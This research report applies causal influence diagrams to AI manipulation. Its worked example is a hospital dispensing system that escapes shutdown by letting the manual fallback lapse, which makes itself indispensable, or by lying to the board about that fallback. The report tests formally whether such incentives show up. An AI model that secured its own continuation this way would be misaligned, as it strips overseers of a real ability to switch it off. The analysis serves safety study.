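# Causal definitions of AI manipulation, applied to systems that change a human's options

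## What the causal definitions are and what they are asked to judge

Causal definitions of manipulation are formal tests for whether an AI system manipulates the people who use or supervise it. They are based on causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what in a situation. Some points in the graph stand for the system's decisions and others for what its training rewards. A researcher can add equations to the graph to calculate whether the system gains anything by changing a given part of the situation, such as a person's opinion or choice. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford developed much of this framework from 2019 onwards. Most of the worked examples concern systems that change what people believe or prefer.

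This report concerns a different case, in which an AI system takes over a service, for instance in a hospital. It does the work well, reports truthfully on everything, and would stop if its overseers (the people or body entitled to shut it down) told it to. Meanwhile, staff who could do the work by hand leave, and the previous supplier closes. The system could have helped to keep these alternatives going, but it lets them disappear. Later, the overseers consider shutting it down, correctly see that this would cause harm, and leave it running. The question is whether the system has manipulated them.

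Nobody has tricked these overseers, and their reasoning is sound, but the system still avoids a shutdown request, just as a successful liar would. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a formal study of how people can keep the power to switch an AI system off, describes the same possibility. An agent that obeys every request, and ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever stopping is better, can still escape shutdown "by making itself indispensable to the human". Once stopping it would do enough damage, even a perfectly watchful overseer has no reason to ask. Carey and Everitt treat this as a loophole and add a separate condition to close it, which leaves open whether the behavior counts as manipulation.

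### Changing beliefs and changing options

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish two ways of influencing a decision: changing the options a person has, or changing how the person understands them. In their example, a car dealership manager wants her sales team to work longer hours. She can change how the team understands an option they already have by pointing out that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts bring extra commission. She can also change the options themselves, either by offering overtime pay, which makes the late shift worth more without changing the team's beliefs about shoppers, or by threatening their jobs, which makes going home early riskier.

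Overtime pay and the threat both change a person's options, but hardly anyone would judge them alike, so knowing that an influence works through options is not enough to tell whether it is objectionable. Susser and colleagues class overtime pay as persuasion and the threat as coercion, because the threat leaves only one acceptable course. They reserve "manipulation" for hidden influence on the decision-making process itself.

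An overseer's "options" here are the actions open to the overseer, together with what each would really lead to. The overseers in the example can press the off switch on the last day exactly as they could on the first, but pressing it would now have different consequences. A system can therefore worsen an overseer's options without taking away any of the available actions.

Writers disagree about whether influencing people by changing their options counts as manipulation. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, count it as one form, alongside manipulation of information and psychological manipulation. The philosopher Robert Noggle identifies three main accounts of manipulation, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, summarise as non-rational influence, trickery and pressure. Only pressure, where the manipulator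 penalises non-compliance, can work while the target fully understands what is happening.

Most definitions written for AI have gone the other way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone by deliberately circumventing or degrading their capacity to reason. It treats coercion, which it describes as a forced restriction of the space of decisions, as related but distinct. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. The experimenters measure it by how far beliefs shift. Such a measure would show no manipulation in the overseers' case, since their beliefs track the facts throughout.

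An earlier definition, in *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), comes closer. It calls a system's communication manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the system and does so for any of three reasons: something has bypassed the human's rational deliberation, the human has adopted a faulty mental state, or the human faces "a cost from the agent for not doing what the agent says". The third reason covers the human's options, but it fits the lapsed alternatives awkwardly. The overseers do face a cost, but the system made no demand or threat; it failed to preserve the alternatives. Whether that cost is "from the agent" depends on what the agent would otherwise have done and what would have happened without it. Causal models are designed for such comparisons, which are hard to make in ordinary language.

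### From causal graphs to influence models

A causal graph consists of nodes, which stand for variables, and arrows, which stand for direct causal effects and never form a loop. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the direction of the arrows in terms of outside intervention. Changing a node from outside changes things downstream of it but nothing upstream.

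The content recommender in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) can illustrate the remaining concepts. An algorithm chooses which posts to show a user, and its objective is clicks. In the simplest version, the posts are either political or apolitical. Three arrows in the causal diagram show that the posts affect the user's opinion and that both posts and opinion affect the number of clicks.

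The graph shows only which nodes depend on which. A structural equation specifies the dependence exactly by giving a node's value as a function of the nodes with arrows into it and one background variable, which represents everything the model leaves out. All the randomness in the model comes from these background variables, which are independent of one another. In an invented example, the background variable for opinion is whether a user is excitable, and six users in ten are. Excitable users who see political posts become agitated, and all other users stay calm. The equation for clicks per ten posts shown is a small table.

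| Posts shown | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 3 clicks | 8 clicks |
| Apolitical | 4 clicks | 5 clicks |

Political posts bring an average of 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6 clicks, and apolitical posts bring 4. Apolitical posts agitate nobody, so no user normally ends up in the bottom right-hand cell. The equation must still cover that cell because an intervention could put a user there.

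An intervention replaces a node's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Fixing opinion at calm is usually written do(opinion = calm). If the posts are political and an experimenter keeps every user calm, clicks fall from 6 to 3 and the posts stay the same.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose a user saw political posts, became agitated and clicked eight times. To work out how often the same user would have clicked on apolitical posts, one infers from the agitation that the user is excitable, fixes the background variable at that value, changes the posts, and runs the equations again. In the result, the user stays calm and clicks four times. A second user, who saw political posts and stayed calm, clicked three times and would have clicked four times on apolitical ones. Political posts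 therefore gain four clicks from the first user and lose one from the second, a difference that does not appear in the averages.

The definitions of manipulation also need a nested counterfactual, in which a change takes effect along only one causal path. In the toy model, one such counterfactual keeps the posts political but gives each user the opinion they would have had after apolitical posts. Every user is then calm, and the recommender gets 3 clicks instead of 6, so half of its clicks depend on what political posts do to opinion. With opinions held fixed in this way, apolitical posts would get more clicks, 4 rather than 3, so the recommender chooses political posts only because of their effect on the user. Everitt and colleagues base their formal test for an incentive on comparisons like the one between 6 and 3 clicks.

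An influence diagram adds to the model by marking the recommender as the one making a choice. Some nodes become decisions, drawn as rectangles, and others become utilities, drawn as octagons. The decision-maker tries to make the total utility as large as possible. Arrows into a decision show what the decision-maker can observe when choosing. Analysts originally used such diagrams to advise people on their own decisions. Everitt and colleagues use them to predict what a machine learning system will do when its training optimises a known objective. The prediction requires no access to the system's internals, but *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the system must be capable enough to find what serves its objective.

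A structural causal influence model is an influence diagram with a structural equation for every node except the decisions. The missing equation is the policy, a rule that takes what the system observes and returns an action. Adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary set of structural equations, which makes all the interventions and counterfactuals above computable. An optimal policy yields the highest expected utility. In the toy recommender, that policy is to show political posts.

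### What the recommender example leaves out

The fuller diagram in *Agent Incentives* has two more nodes: the user's original opinions, and a model of those opinions that the recommender uses to select posts. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but the recommender might instead select polarising posts to make the user's clicks more predictable, since a more emotional user may be easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, provided the predictions reflect those original preferences and not the effect of earlier posts.

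Everything in this example happens in the user's head. Carey and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on an earlier version: "The state of the world in this case is your brain". The diagram has no node for what else the user might read or how hard it would be to leave. Suppose the recommender gained its extra clicks because rival sites had closed and the user had nowhere else to go. The user's opinions would not have changed, so an analyst who checked only the opinion node would find nothing wrong. The remedy would not obviously help either, because it shields the user's opinions and the damage is to the user's options.

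The method may not share the example's gap, since a structural causal influence model can include any variable for which somebody can write an equation, including the state of the alternatives. But each definition of manipulation has to be checked to see whether it still gives sensible answers when the model includes that variable.

### Two families of definition

The first family comes from Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They reviewed earlier accounts of manipulation, by humans and by machines, and found that these vary along four axes:

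- incentives: whether the system's training rewards it for changing people's behaviour or states of mind
- intent: whether the system produces the change as part of something like reasoning or planning toward an objective
- covertness: how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to influence them
- harm: whether the influence leaves the person worse off

Carroll and colleagues describe the difficulties of including each axis and of leaving it out, but they do not combine the axes into a definition. They lean towards treating covertness as a prerequisite and state that no consensus definition exists. A definition could require any one or more of the four axes, which gives fifteen candidates before anyone has decided how to measure an axis or where to put a threshold. Their paper therefore does not determine whether the system with the lapsed alternatives is manipulative,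 but one can assess the system on each axis and see under which candidates it would count as manipulative.

The second family starts from the human's decision. Russell has suggested that an advanced AI system might manipulate its human overseer to obtain reward, and Everitt and colleagues note that one can read this as an incentive to control the overseer's behaviour. Modelling that incentive requires a node for the behaviour. Carey and Everitt include one in their model of shutdown, where the AI system's first decision affects the human's request, which affects the system's second decision (whether to obey), then the shutdown itself and finally utility. This utility is the human's, whereas the utility in the recommender diagram is the system's own reward, which measures what the system gains by steering a person rather than how the person fares.

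Carey and Everitt model the human's request with an equation, not as a decision node. The equation turns what the human knows into a request to stop or to continue. This is a simplification, because the request is a human decision. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which extends influence diagrams to several agents who respond to one another, notes that work on incentives had until then covered only one agent making one decision. The simplification matters little here, because anyone who knows how overseers respond to their circumstances can calculate what a system gains by altering those circumstances.

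Definitions of this second kind are better at detecting changed options because they count any influence on the request, whether the system gives a false report or actually makes the consequences of stopping worse. But they risk being too broad. Overtime pay and good service also work by influencing people's decisions. A test that counts every influence on the overseers' request may therefore have trouble distinguishing a system that let the alternatives disappear from one that was better than they were.

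Much also depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. Carroll and colleagues warn that the right nodes and arrows for a training setup are often ambiguous. In the overseers' case, a careless choice could decide the verdict in advance. If a single node, "the overseers' view of shutdown", represents both how well off they would be without the system and what they believe about it, then a lie and the loss of an alternative are the same event in the model, and no test applied to the model can distinguish them.

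## Drawing the diagram so that options and beliefs are separate

A modeller has to give a lie and a lost option separate nodes to tell them apart. Those nodes need something to connect to, so the diagram starts with what the system does before the shutdown, what the overseer asks for and what happens next. The modeller then adds the overseer's options, followed by the overseer's beliefs, and finally chooses whether to model the overseer as a fixed rule or as a second decision-maker.

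### The path from the system's first decision to the overseer's payoff

The model of shutdown by Carey and Everitt must contain this path:

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

D1 is the system's first decision, H the human's request, D2 the system's decision whether to obey, and U the human's utility. S records whether the system and any subagents it has created have really stopped. Each arrow can stand for a longer chain of causes, and a modeller may add other variables around the path.

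Keeping D2 separate from S allows for cases where the choice and the outcome differ. A system may try to stop after handing its work to other programs that keep running, or a person may cut the power whatever the system chooses. Carey and Everitt treat a single request as a snapshot of a longer interaction, so D1 covers every decision the system has made up to that moment. The example below needs this breadth because manual skills in a hospital fade over months.

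U is the human overseer's utility, not the system's reward, so the modeller adds a reward node, R, and marks it as the system's objective. U stays in the diagram as an ordinary node. If the modeller marked U as the objective instead, the modelled system would serve the overseer as well as it could, leaving nothing to test.

### The overseer's options: a hospital example

Suppose an AI system runs a hospital's drug dispensing, and the hospital's board is the overseer. The board has two options. Leaving the system on is worth V, which is +4 or −6 with equal chance, depending on how well the system handles unusual prescriptions. Shutting it down is worth K, the shutdown payoff. At the start K is 0, because the pharmacists can still dispense by hand. The board sees V and shuts the system down exactly when V is below what the board believes K to be. The system's reward is 1 if it stays on and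 0 otherwise.

A system that maximised this reward would ignore a shutdown request if it could. To keep plain disobedience out of the example, the board's switch cuts the power directly, so D2 has no effect and the system can influence its reward only through D1. It has four policies to choose from:

- keep: the system leaves everything as it is
- absorb: it lets the manual fallback lapse, so that K really is −8, and the board knows this
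- misreport: K stays at 0, but the system convinces the board that it is −8
- improve: it learns to handle unusual prescriptions, which raises the bad value of V from −6 to +1

| Policy | Chance of continuing | AI reward | Overseer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Absorb | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Misreport | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Improve | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Under keep, the board leaves the system on when V is +4 and shuts it down when V is −6, for an average of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. Under absorb, the board leaves the system on even when V is −6, because shutting it down would bring −8, so the average is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1. Under misreport, the board makes the same choices and gets the same average, but leaving the system on in the bad case is a mistake, because shutting it down would have brought 0. Under improve, both values of V are above 0, so the board is right to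 leave the system on every time.

The tests in later sections compare each of the other policies with keep, one pair at a time. If the system could choose among all four, absorb, misreport and improve would tie at the full reward of 1. Whether the system needed the fallback to lapse would then depend on whether better service was available, even though that availability does not change what the lapse does to the board.

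Lowering K is one way to model a lost option. Another is to constrain which actions a decision-maker can take given what has happened earlier, as Benthall and Lujan (2026) do in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*. In their economic example, a consumer cannot spend more than they have. A modeller could use such a constraint to delete the board's shutdown action once the fallback has gone. Their models have a single decision-maker, so the board would have to take that role. Deleting the action would suit a case where the law forbids a hospital to operate without a dispensing service. Here, though, the switch still works, and several later tests depend on the consequences of using it, which a model without the action could not give.

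### Splitting belief from fact

Absorb and misreport have identical rows in the table, so no test that uses only those three columns can tell them apart. Adding a node, B, for what the board believes K to be doesn't separate them either, because B is −8 under both policies. An accurate belief changes when the facts change, so a real loss can change a belief node just as a lie can.

If the modeller intervenes to fix B at 0, the board shuts the system down when V is −6 under either policy, and the chance of continuing falls from 1 to 0.5. This helps the board only under misreport, where its average payoff returns to 2. Under absorb, the board shuts down a system it can no longer do without, gets −8 in the bad case and averages −2, which is worse than the −1 it averaged when it knew the truth. Yet the equal fall in the chance of continuing makes it look as though, under both policies, the system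 profits by changing what the board believes and the board's beliefs need protecting.

If the hospital's fallback lapsed without the board noticing, the same figures would give the system a reward of 0.5, no more than under keep. The system gains from absorb only because the board is well informed. An audit of the system's reports would therefore find nothing wrong, and an audit that made the board better informed about the fallback could raise the system's reward.

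To separate the two policies, the modeller replaces B with a belief error, E, which is the believed shutdown payoff minus the real one. E is −8 under misreport and 0 under the other three policies. The board's belief is now K + E, and the equations are:

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| V, value of continuing | +4 or −6 with equal chance; under improve, +4 or +1 |
| K, shutdown payoff | −8 under absorb, otherwise 0 |
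| E, belief error | −8 under misreport, otherwise 0 |
| H, the board's request | shut down if V < K + E, otherwise continue |
| S, whether the system is on | off if the board requests shutdown, otherwise on |
| R, AI reward | 1 if on, 0 if off |
| U, overseer's payoff | V if on, K if off |

The diagram can include only two of B, K and E, because any two determine the third by arithmetic. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) explains the problem with nodes whose connection is logical rather than causal. In its example, two agents both care about the number of bicycles in the world, but one wants more and the other wants fewer. If each agent's utility had its own node, nobody could change one of those nodes independently of the other, although causal models assume that each node has its own mechanism. Dropping B avoids this problem and leaves one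 node for the facts and one for the mistake.

Interventions on K and E now have different effects. The table gives the chance of continuing after each one.

| Policy | No intervention | B fixed at 0 | K fixed at 0 | E fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Misreport | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Improve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Restoring the fallback undoes *absorb* without affecting *misreport*, and correcting the board's mistake undoes *misreport* without affecting *absorb*. Neither affects *improve*, which works through V.

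The result depends on fixing K at 0 without changing E, which assumes that the board would have known if the fallback had survived. If the board reviewed its fallback only once a year, its beliefs would often be out of date, and its error would depend on how much K had changed since the last review. The modeller would then need an arrow from K to E, and part of the effect of a lapse would come through the board's mistakes. If the system could also lie about its own performance, the modeller would need a second error node, for V.

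Another approach infers belief from behaviour instead of giving it a node in the diagram. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. In the paper's war game, a signaller is strong 90% of the time and always defends its position, and a target attacks only if the signaller retreats. When the signaller is weak, the target does not attack, although it would have done so had it observed the weakness. By this definition, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

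When V is −6, this definition gives the hospital board a belief that K is −8 under both absorb and misreport, which is true under absorb and false under misreport. When V is +4, the definition gives the board no belief about K, because the board would continue whether K were −8 or 0. Sahbane and colleagues count influence as deception only if it involves a false belief, so absorb is not deceptive on their account. However, an analyst must know K's true value to reach that verdict, and so still needs a node for K.

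### Modelling the overseer as a rule or as a second agent

So far the board has been a rule that determines its request from V, K and E. In a multi-agent influence diagram, which *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts with the one-agent kind, the other party also chooses strategically. Carey and Everitt model the human as a rule because they are analysing the AI system's decision problem. Such a rule is often called a chance node, even if nothing about it is random. Their rule can be anything, whereas the off-switch game, an earlier model of the same situation, covers only humans who choose rationally or nearly so.

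A structural causal game would give the board its own decision node and utility node. The board and the system may then each have a best decision rule that depends on the other's, so it matters whether the board knows what the system is doing when the board chooses its rule.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* illustrates this with a job market. Workers are hard-working or lazy, and a firm uses an automated hiring system whose only information about a worker is whether they went to university. If someone sends a worker to university without the firm's knowledge, the hiring rule doesn't change. If the firm learns in advance that a lottery decides who attends, it can no longer infer from a degree whether a worker is hard-working, and its best response is to offer everyone a job.

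The same distinction separates absorb from misreport, since only misreport depends on deceiving the board. Suppose the board knows the system's policy before choosing its own rule. If the policy is misreport, the board disregards the claim that K is −8 and shuts the system down when V is −6, so the system's reward drops back to 0.5. If the policy is absorb, knowing it does not help the board. The fallback has lapsed, so K really is −8, continuing is still the better choice, and the system still gets its full reward.

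A successful lie is hard to represent in a multi-agent diagram. As Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, such diagrams assume that all agents start with correct beliefs about the world and about one another's beliefs. Agents can still make mistakes under this assumption, as the target in the war game does with one signaller in ten. But if an agent knows the odds and the other side's policy and reasons correctly, its errors average out to zero, so it could not make the board's error under misreport, which is −8 in every case.

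Foxabbott and colleagues remove the assumption by giving each agent its own diagram, which includes its beliefs about the other agents' diagrams. In their example, a human is testing whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, while the system believes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. The system may then hide a high capability that the human can see, and the human refuses to deploy the system. That outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the system believes it is playing. In the hospital example, K would be 0 in the true diagram and −8 in the board's. This is more faithful than a single error node, but it adds a lot of complexity to represent one wrong number.

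Whether an overseer should count as an agent is partly an empirical question. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that learns that the cheese has moved will turn the other way, but a thermostat will go on as before if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. A board meets this definition if it reconsiders its rule when circumstances change, but not if it shuts the system down whenever errors exceed 2% and never revisits that figure. Kenton and colleagues observe that people may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others".

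The test also affects what D1 stands for. A dispensing system may no longer adapt once its training has ended, so the agent in the diagram is the system together with the process that trained it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the test needs extra nodes for the mechanisms behind the ordinary ones, and that the same causal model can contain an agent when drawn with those nodes but not without them.

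A rule is the better choice for this example because it allows the board to be wrong every time and is enough to work out what the system gains from each policy. Sahbane and colleagues made a similar simplification in their experiments, holding the target's policy fixed while they trained the signaller. However, a rule can't represent foresight. Suppose the board could have declined to install the system, for a payoff of 0. A strategic board that expected keep would have installed it for an average payoff of 2, and one that expected absorb would have refused, since −1 is less than 0. It might also have insisted that the pharmacists keep practising. To study what overseers should do in advance, a modeller needs to represent the board as an agent with an earlier decision of its own.

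### Nodes that the system may not share, and nodes that the modeller forgets

The distinctions between V, K and E matter to the board, but Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may not divide up the world in the same way. It may not separate a person's preferences, the person's beliefs and itself, so its planning might not look like planning to influence anyone, even when influence is the result. A dispensing system trained only to stay on might track a single quantity, such as how unlikely a shutdown request is, which rises when the service improves, when the fallback lapses and when the board believes something false.

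The numbers in the hospital example would stay the same whatever concepts the system uses, because the rewards follow from the equations. Claims about what the system is planning depend more on those concepts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help in choosing nodes. They cite agents trained to play capture-the-flag whose neural activity tracked the status of the flag, and language models trained on transcripts of a board game that learned to represent the board. Both cases are encouraging, but they involve a game's present state, whereas K is what would happen if the hospital switched the system off, which it doesn't do during ordinary operation.

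Whatever the system does, a modeller can also lose K as a separate variable by drawing a single node for V − K, which is how much better it is to continue than to stop. This difference is natural to measure because it is all that a well-informed board needs for its decision, and a hospital could estimate it by asking its departments how much they would lose without the system.

| Policy | V − K in the good case | V − K in the bad case | Average |
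|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | +4 | −6 | −1 |
| Absorb | +12 | +2 | +7 |
| Improve | +4 | +1 | +2.5 |

By this measure, absorb is the best of the three policies and scores nearly three times as high as improve, although it leaves the board 3 points worse off than keep. The measure counts the loss of the fallback as a benefit of the system.

Treating K as a constant leads to a different mistake. If the modeller fixes the shutdown payoff at 0, a board that tolerates a service worth −6 appears to be acting against its own interests. The diagram then allows only confusion or deception as an explanation, so an investigator who relied on it would look for deception that had not occurred.

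## Testing for an incentive to control the overseer's decision

An AI system has a reason to influence its overseer's request only if a different request would bring it more reward and it has some way of getting that request. Value of control, an older concept from decision analysis, covers only the gain. A variable has positive value of control if the decision-maker could expect more utility by choosing that variable's equation as well as its own policy. Everitt and colleagues define it by this inequality:

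max over π of 𝔼[R]  <  max over π and g of 𝔼[R_g]

Here π is the system's policy, R is its reward and 𝔼 is the average over chance. The new equation for the variable is g, and R_g is the reward once g has replaced the old one. (Everitt and colleagues write U for the agent's utility, but in the hospital example U is the board's payoff.)

Suppose the hospital system's only policy were keep. Its expected reward would be 0.5, because the board shuts it down whenever V is −6. If the system could also set the board's request, it would always choose "continue" and raise its expected reward to 1. The request therefore has value of control. So do V, K and the belief error, since a suitable value of any of them would keep the system on.

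Value of control can be positive even for things a system has no power over. Carey and colleagues give the example of a chess program, which would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation but cannot bring it about. The opposite error is that the value of controlling the request can be zero even though the system is getting exactly the request it needs. This happens once absorb is available, because the best attainable reward is already 1 and writing the board's requests would add nothing.

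### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues propose a test that requires both the gain and the means. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy,

𝔼[R(X_d) | pa]  ≠  𝔼[R | pa]

| Symbol | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| R | the agent's total utility | 1 if the system stays on, 0 if not |
| X | the variable under test | for instance H, the board's request |
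| d | another decision the agent could have made | keep |
| X_d | the value X would have had under d | the request the board would have made under keep |
| R(X_d) | the agent's utility if X alone takes that value | the reward under absorb, but with the request from keep |
| pa | what the agent observes before deciding | nothing, so it drops out |
| 𝔼 | the average over chance, given an optimal policy | the average of the good and bad cases |

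This is the kind of nested counterfactual that cut the toy recommender's clicks from 6 to 3. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the copy that works through X affects the agent's utility.

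The inequality can hold whether the influence raises or lowers the system's reward. Suppose an upgrade would ensure that the system stays on, except that installing it obliges the system to disclose an old fault, which lowers the chance of staying on to 0.9. If the board knew only what it would have known under keep, the reward would rise from 0.9 to 1. The system then has an "incentive" on the board's knowledge of the fault, even though the disclosure lowers its reward.

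Carey and colleagues state explicitly that one alternative decision d is enough to establish the inequality. Any decision the system could have made will do, even if it isn't an innocent baseline, which matters when a fallback lapses through neglect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, instead say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's preferences, beliefs or other mental states develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing. But "doing nothing" is ambiguous in the hospital. If it means dispensing drugs and ignoring the pharmacists' skills, the fallback lapses under inaction too, and absorb doesn't count as influence. Whether absorb is an act or an omission doesn't matter for the instrumental control incentive, because keep was available.

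### Reading the incentive off the graph

The formula requires an equation for every node. Everitt and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs only the arrows. A diagram "admits" an instrumental control incentive on X, meaning that at least one set of equations that fits the diagram would produce the incentive, if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the agent's utility.

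The criterion is sound, meaning that without such a path there is no incentive. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the system decides, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to the reward, then changing X doesn't affect the reward. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal.

The test is also complete, meaning that whenever the path exists, some set of equations produces the incentive. To show this, let the decision be 0 or 1, have each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. The reward then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. If X instead takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the equations carry that 0 to the reward, which falls from 1 to 0. This construction works for any diagram with the path, so nobody could rule out more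 cases from the arrows alone.

In the hospital diagram, paths run from D1 through V, K and E to H, and from there through S to R. All five variables between D1 and R therefore meet the criterion. The board's payoff, U, does not, because no arrow leads from U to R. Absorb lowers U from 2 to −1, but the system gains nothing from the loss itself. The loss is a side effect, which Everitt and colleagues exclude from their test. The lapse of the fallback is not a side effect, because the system's reward depends on it.

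### The test applied to absorb

When keep and absorb are the only policies, absorb is optimal, with an expected reward of 1. To test for a control incentive, we let the fallback lapse but hold the board's decision as it would be under keep. The board then lets the system continue when V is +4 and shuts it down when V is −6, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Because this differs from 1, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the board's decision.

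The system also has an incentive to control the shutdown payoff and, in the version of the diagram with a belief node, the board's belief. Both are 0 under keep, and restoring either one to 0 lowers the reward to 0.5. Absorb works only if the board knows about the lapse, so the incentive to control the board's belief does not mean that the system gains from a false belief.

The belief error, E, is 0 under both policies, so the system has no incentive to control it. The graph alone cannot show this, because it includes an arrow from D1 to E to allow for lying. The equations show that absorb does not change E.

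### The same incentive for lying and for better service

The next table pairs each of the other three policies with keep. Each cell in the last five columns gives the expected reward when one variable takes its value under keep and the policy determines everything else.

| Policy | Actual reward | H, request | K, shutdown payoff | B, belief | E, belief error | V, value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
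| Absorb | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Misreport | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Improve | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The request column is the same in every row. A system that stays on because it has learned to handle unusual prescriptions has the same incentive to control the board's decision as one that lies about the fallback or lets it lapse. The board's payoff averages 2.5 when the system improves and −1 in the other two cases, but the formula doesn't include that payoff. The test therefore detects a change in options that a measure of false belief would miss, but it can't distinguish that change from a lie or a real improvement.

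The columns for K, E and V do differ, and an analyst could use them to find out how a system secures its continued use. They become harder to read if the system works through two variables at once, as a real one well might. Suppose that one policy raises the bad value of V to +1 and also lets K fall to −8:

- with K back at 0, the board still continues, because +1 is more than 0
- with V back at −6, the board still continues, because −6 is more than −8
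- with both back at their old values, the board shuts the system down in the bad case, and the reward falls to 0.5

The request has the incentive, but neither V nor K has it on its own. A hospital that tested only the fallback would miss the incentive and clear this system.

The inequality must hold under every optimal policy, which is another reason to pair each policy with keep. If absorb and misreport were both available, the test on K would be negative because K makes no difference under misreport, though the test on the request would still be positive.

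### Limits of the test

The definition describes optimal policies, and training may not produce one. Everitt and colleagues also point out that their graphical results don't measure the relative strength of incentives. An analyst who has all the equations can calculate that the hospital system would lose 0.5, but the test would also be positive if absorb raised the chance of continuing only from 0.5 to 0.51. The analyst also can't add up the losses for different variables. Under absorb, the 0.5 for K and the 0.5 for the request are the same loss, measured at two points along one path.

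An analyst must also know which variables affect which. Everitt and colleagues think this is less of a problem for AI systems than elsewhere, because many of the causal relationships follow from how designers set up an agent and its objective. For example, the designers create the arrow from S to R when they choose the reward, but the arrow from D1 to K depends on whether pharmacists leave or lose their skills once they have nothing to dispense.

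The single-decision test can mislead when something else in the model adapts. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with actor-critic training, where an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them by predicting the reward they will bring. The actor's objective is a good score, and no path runs from its action through the state of the world to that score, so formally it has no incentive to control the state. But it behaves as if it had one, because the critic learns to give high scores to actions that lead to rewarding states.

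Even a correct finding of no incentive on one variable may offer little protection. Carey and colleagues warn that an incentive on one variable can produce the same decisions as an incentive on a proxy for it. Suppose a dispensing system's reward depended only on reducing the pharmacy's wage bill, and not on whether the system stayed on. It would have an incentive to reduce the number of pharmacists but none on K or on the board's request, and the fallback would still disappear.

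### Whether an incentive amounts to manipulation

Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. It is not sufficient because a system may never act on it. The system may have had too little data, training or capacity, or its training may have settled on a policy that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Carroll and colleagues also observe in their 2024 paper that a system can't learn a form of influence that takes more steps than its training takes into account. If training scored each week of dispensing separately, the system might never learn that neglecting the fallback raises its score months later.

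A system can learn to exploit such an incentive without being specially designed to do so. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a simulation of media recommendation in which Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how much future reward each action will bring, learned to choose recommendations that changed users' preferences. The experiment doesn't show how readily a system would learn to remove a hospital's fallback, because the users were simulated and the algorithm changed their preferences rather than their options.

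Carroll and colleagues argue that manipulation does not require an incentive. In their extreme example, a system with random initial settings could, with a tiny probability, behave in a thoroughly manipulative way before any training had rewarded it. They also describe a more likely route, in which language models pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating text from the internet. An analyst who looked only at the objective would miss this cause, which lies in the training data. They still consider incentives crucial in practice because they expect a significant share of learned manipulation to come from them.

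The hospital example is also an objection to treating an incentive as sufficient for manipulation, even if the system reliably pursues it. Under improve, the system has the incentive and acts on it successfully, but few people would say that it manipulates the board by dispensing drugs more safely.

Some researchers accept that consequence. Carroll and colleagues describe a conservative proposal, which they trace to *User Tampering* and other work, to classify all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Because intent is hard to measure, a regulator might apply the proposal by counting any influence that a system's training rewards. The regulator could do this before deployment, without having to settle which changes in people are harmful. This approach would also cover absorb, which narrower definitions leave out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),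 for example, describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and absorb doesn't fit that description because the hospital's board is aware of everything that matters.

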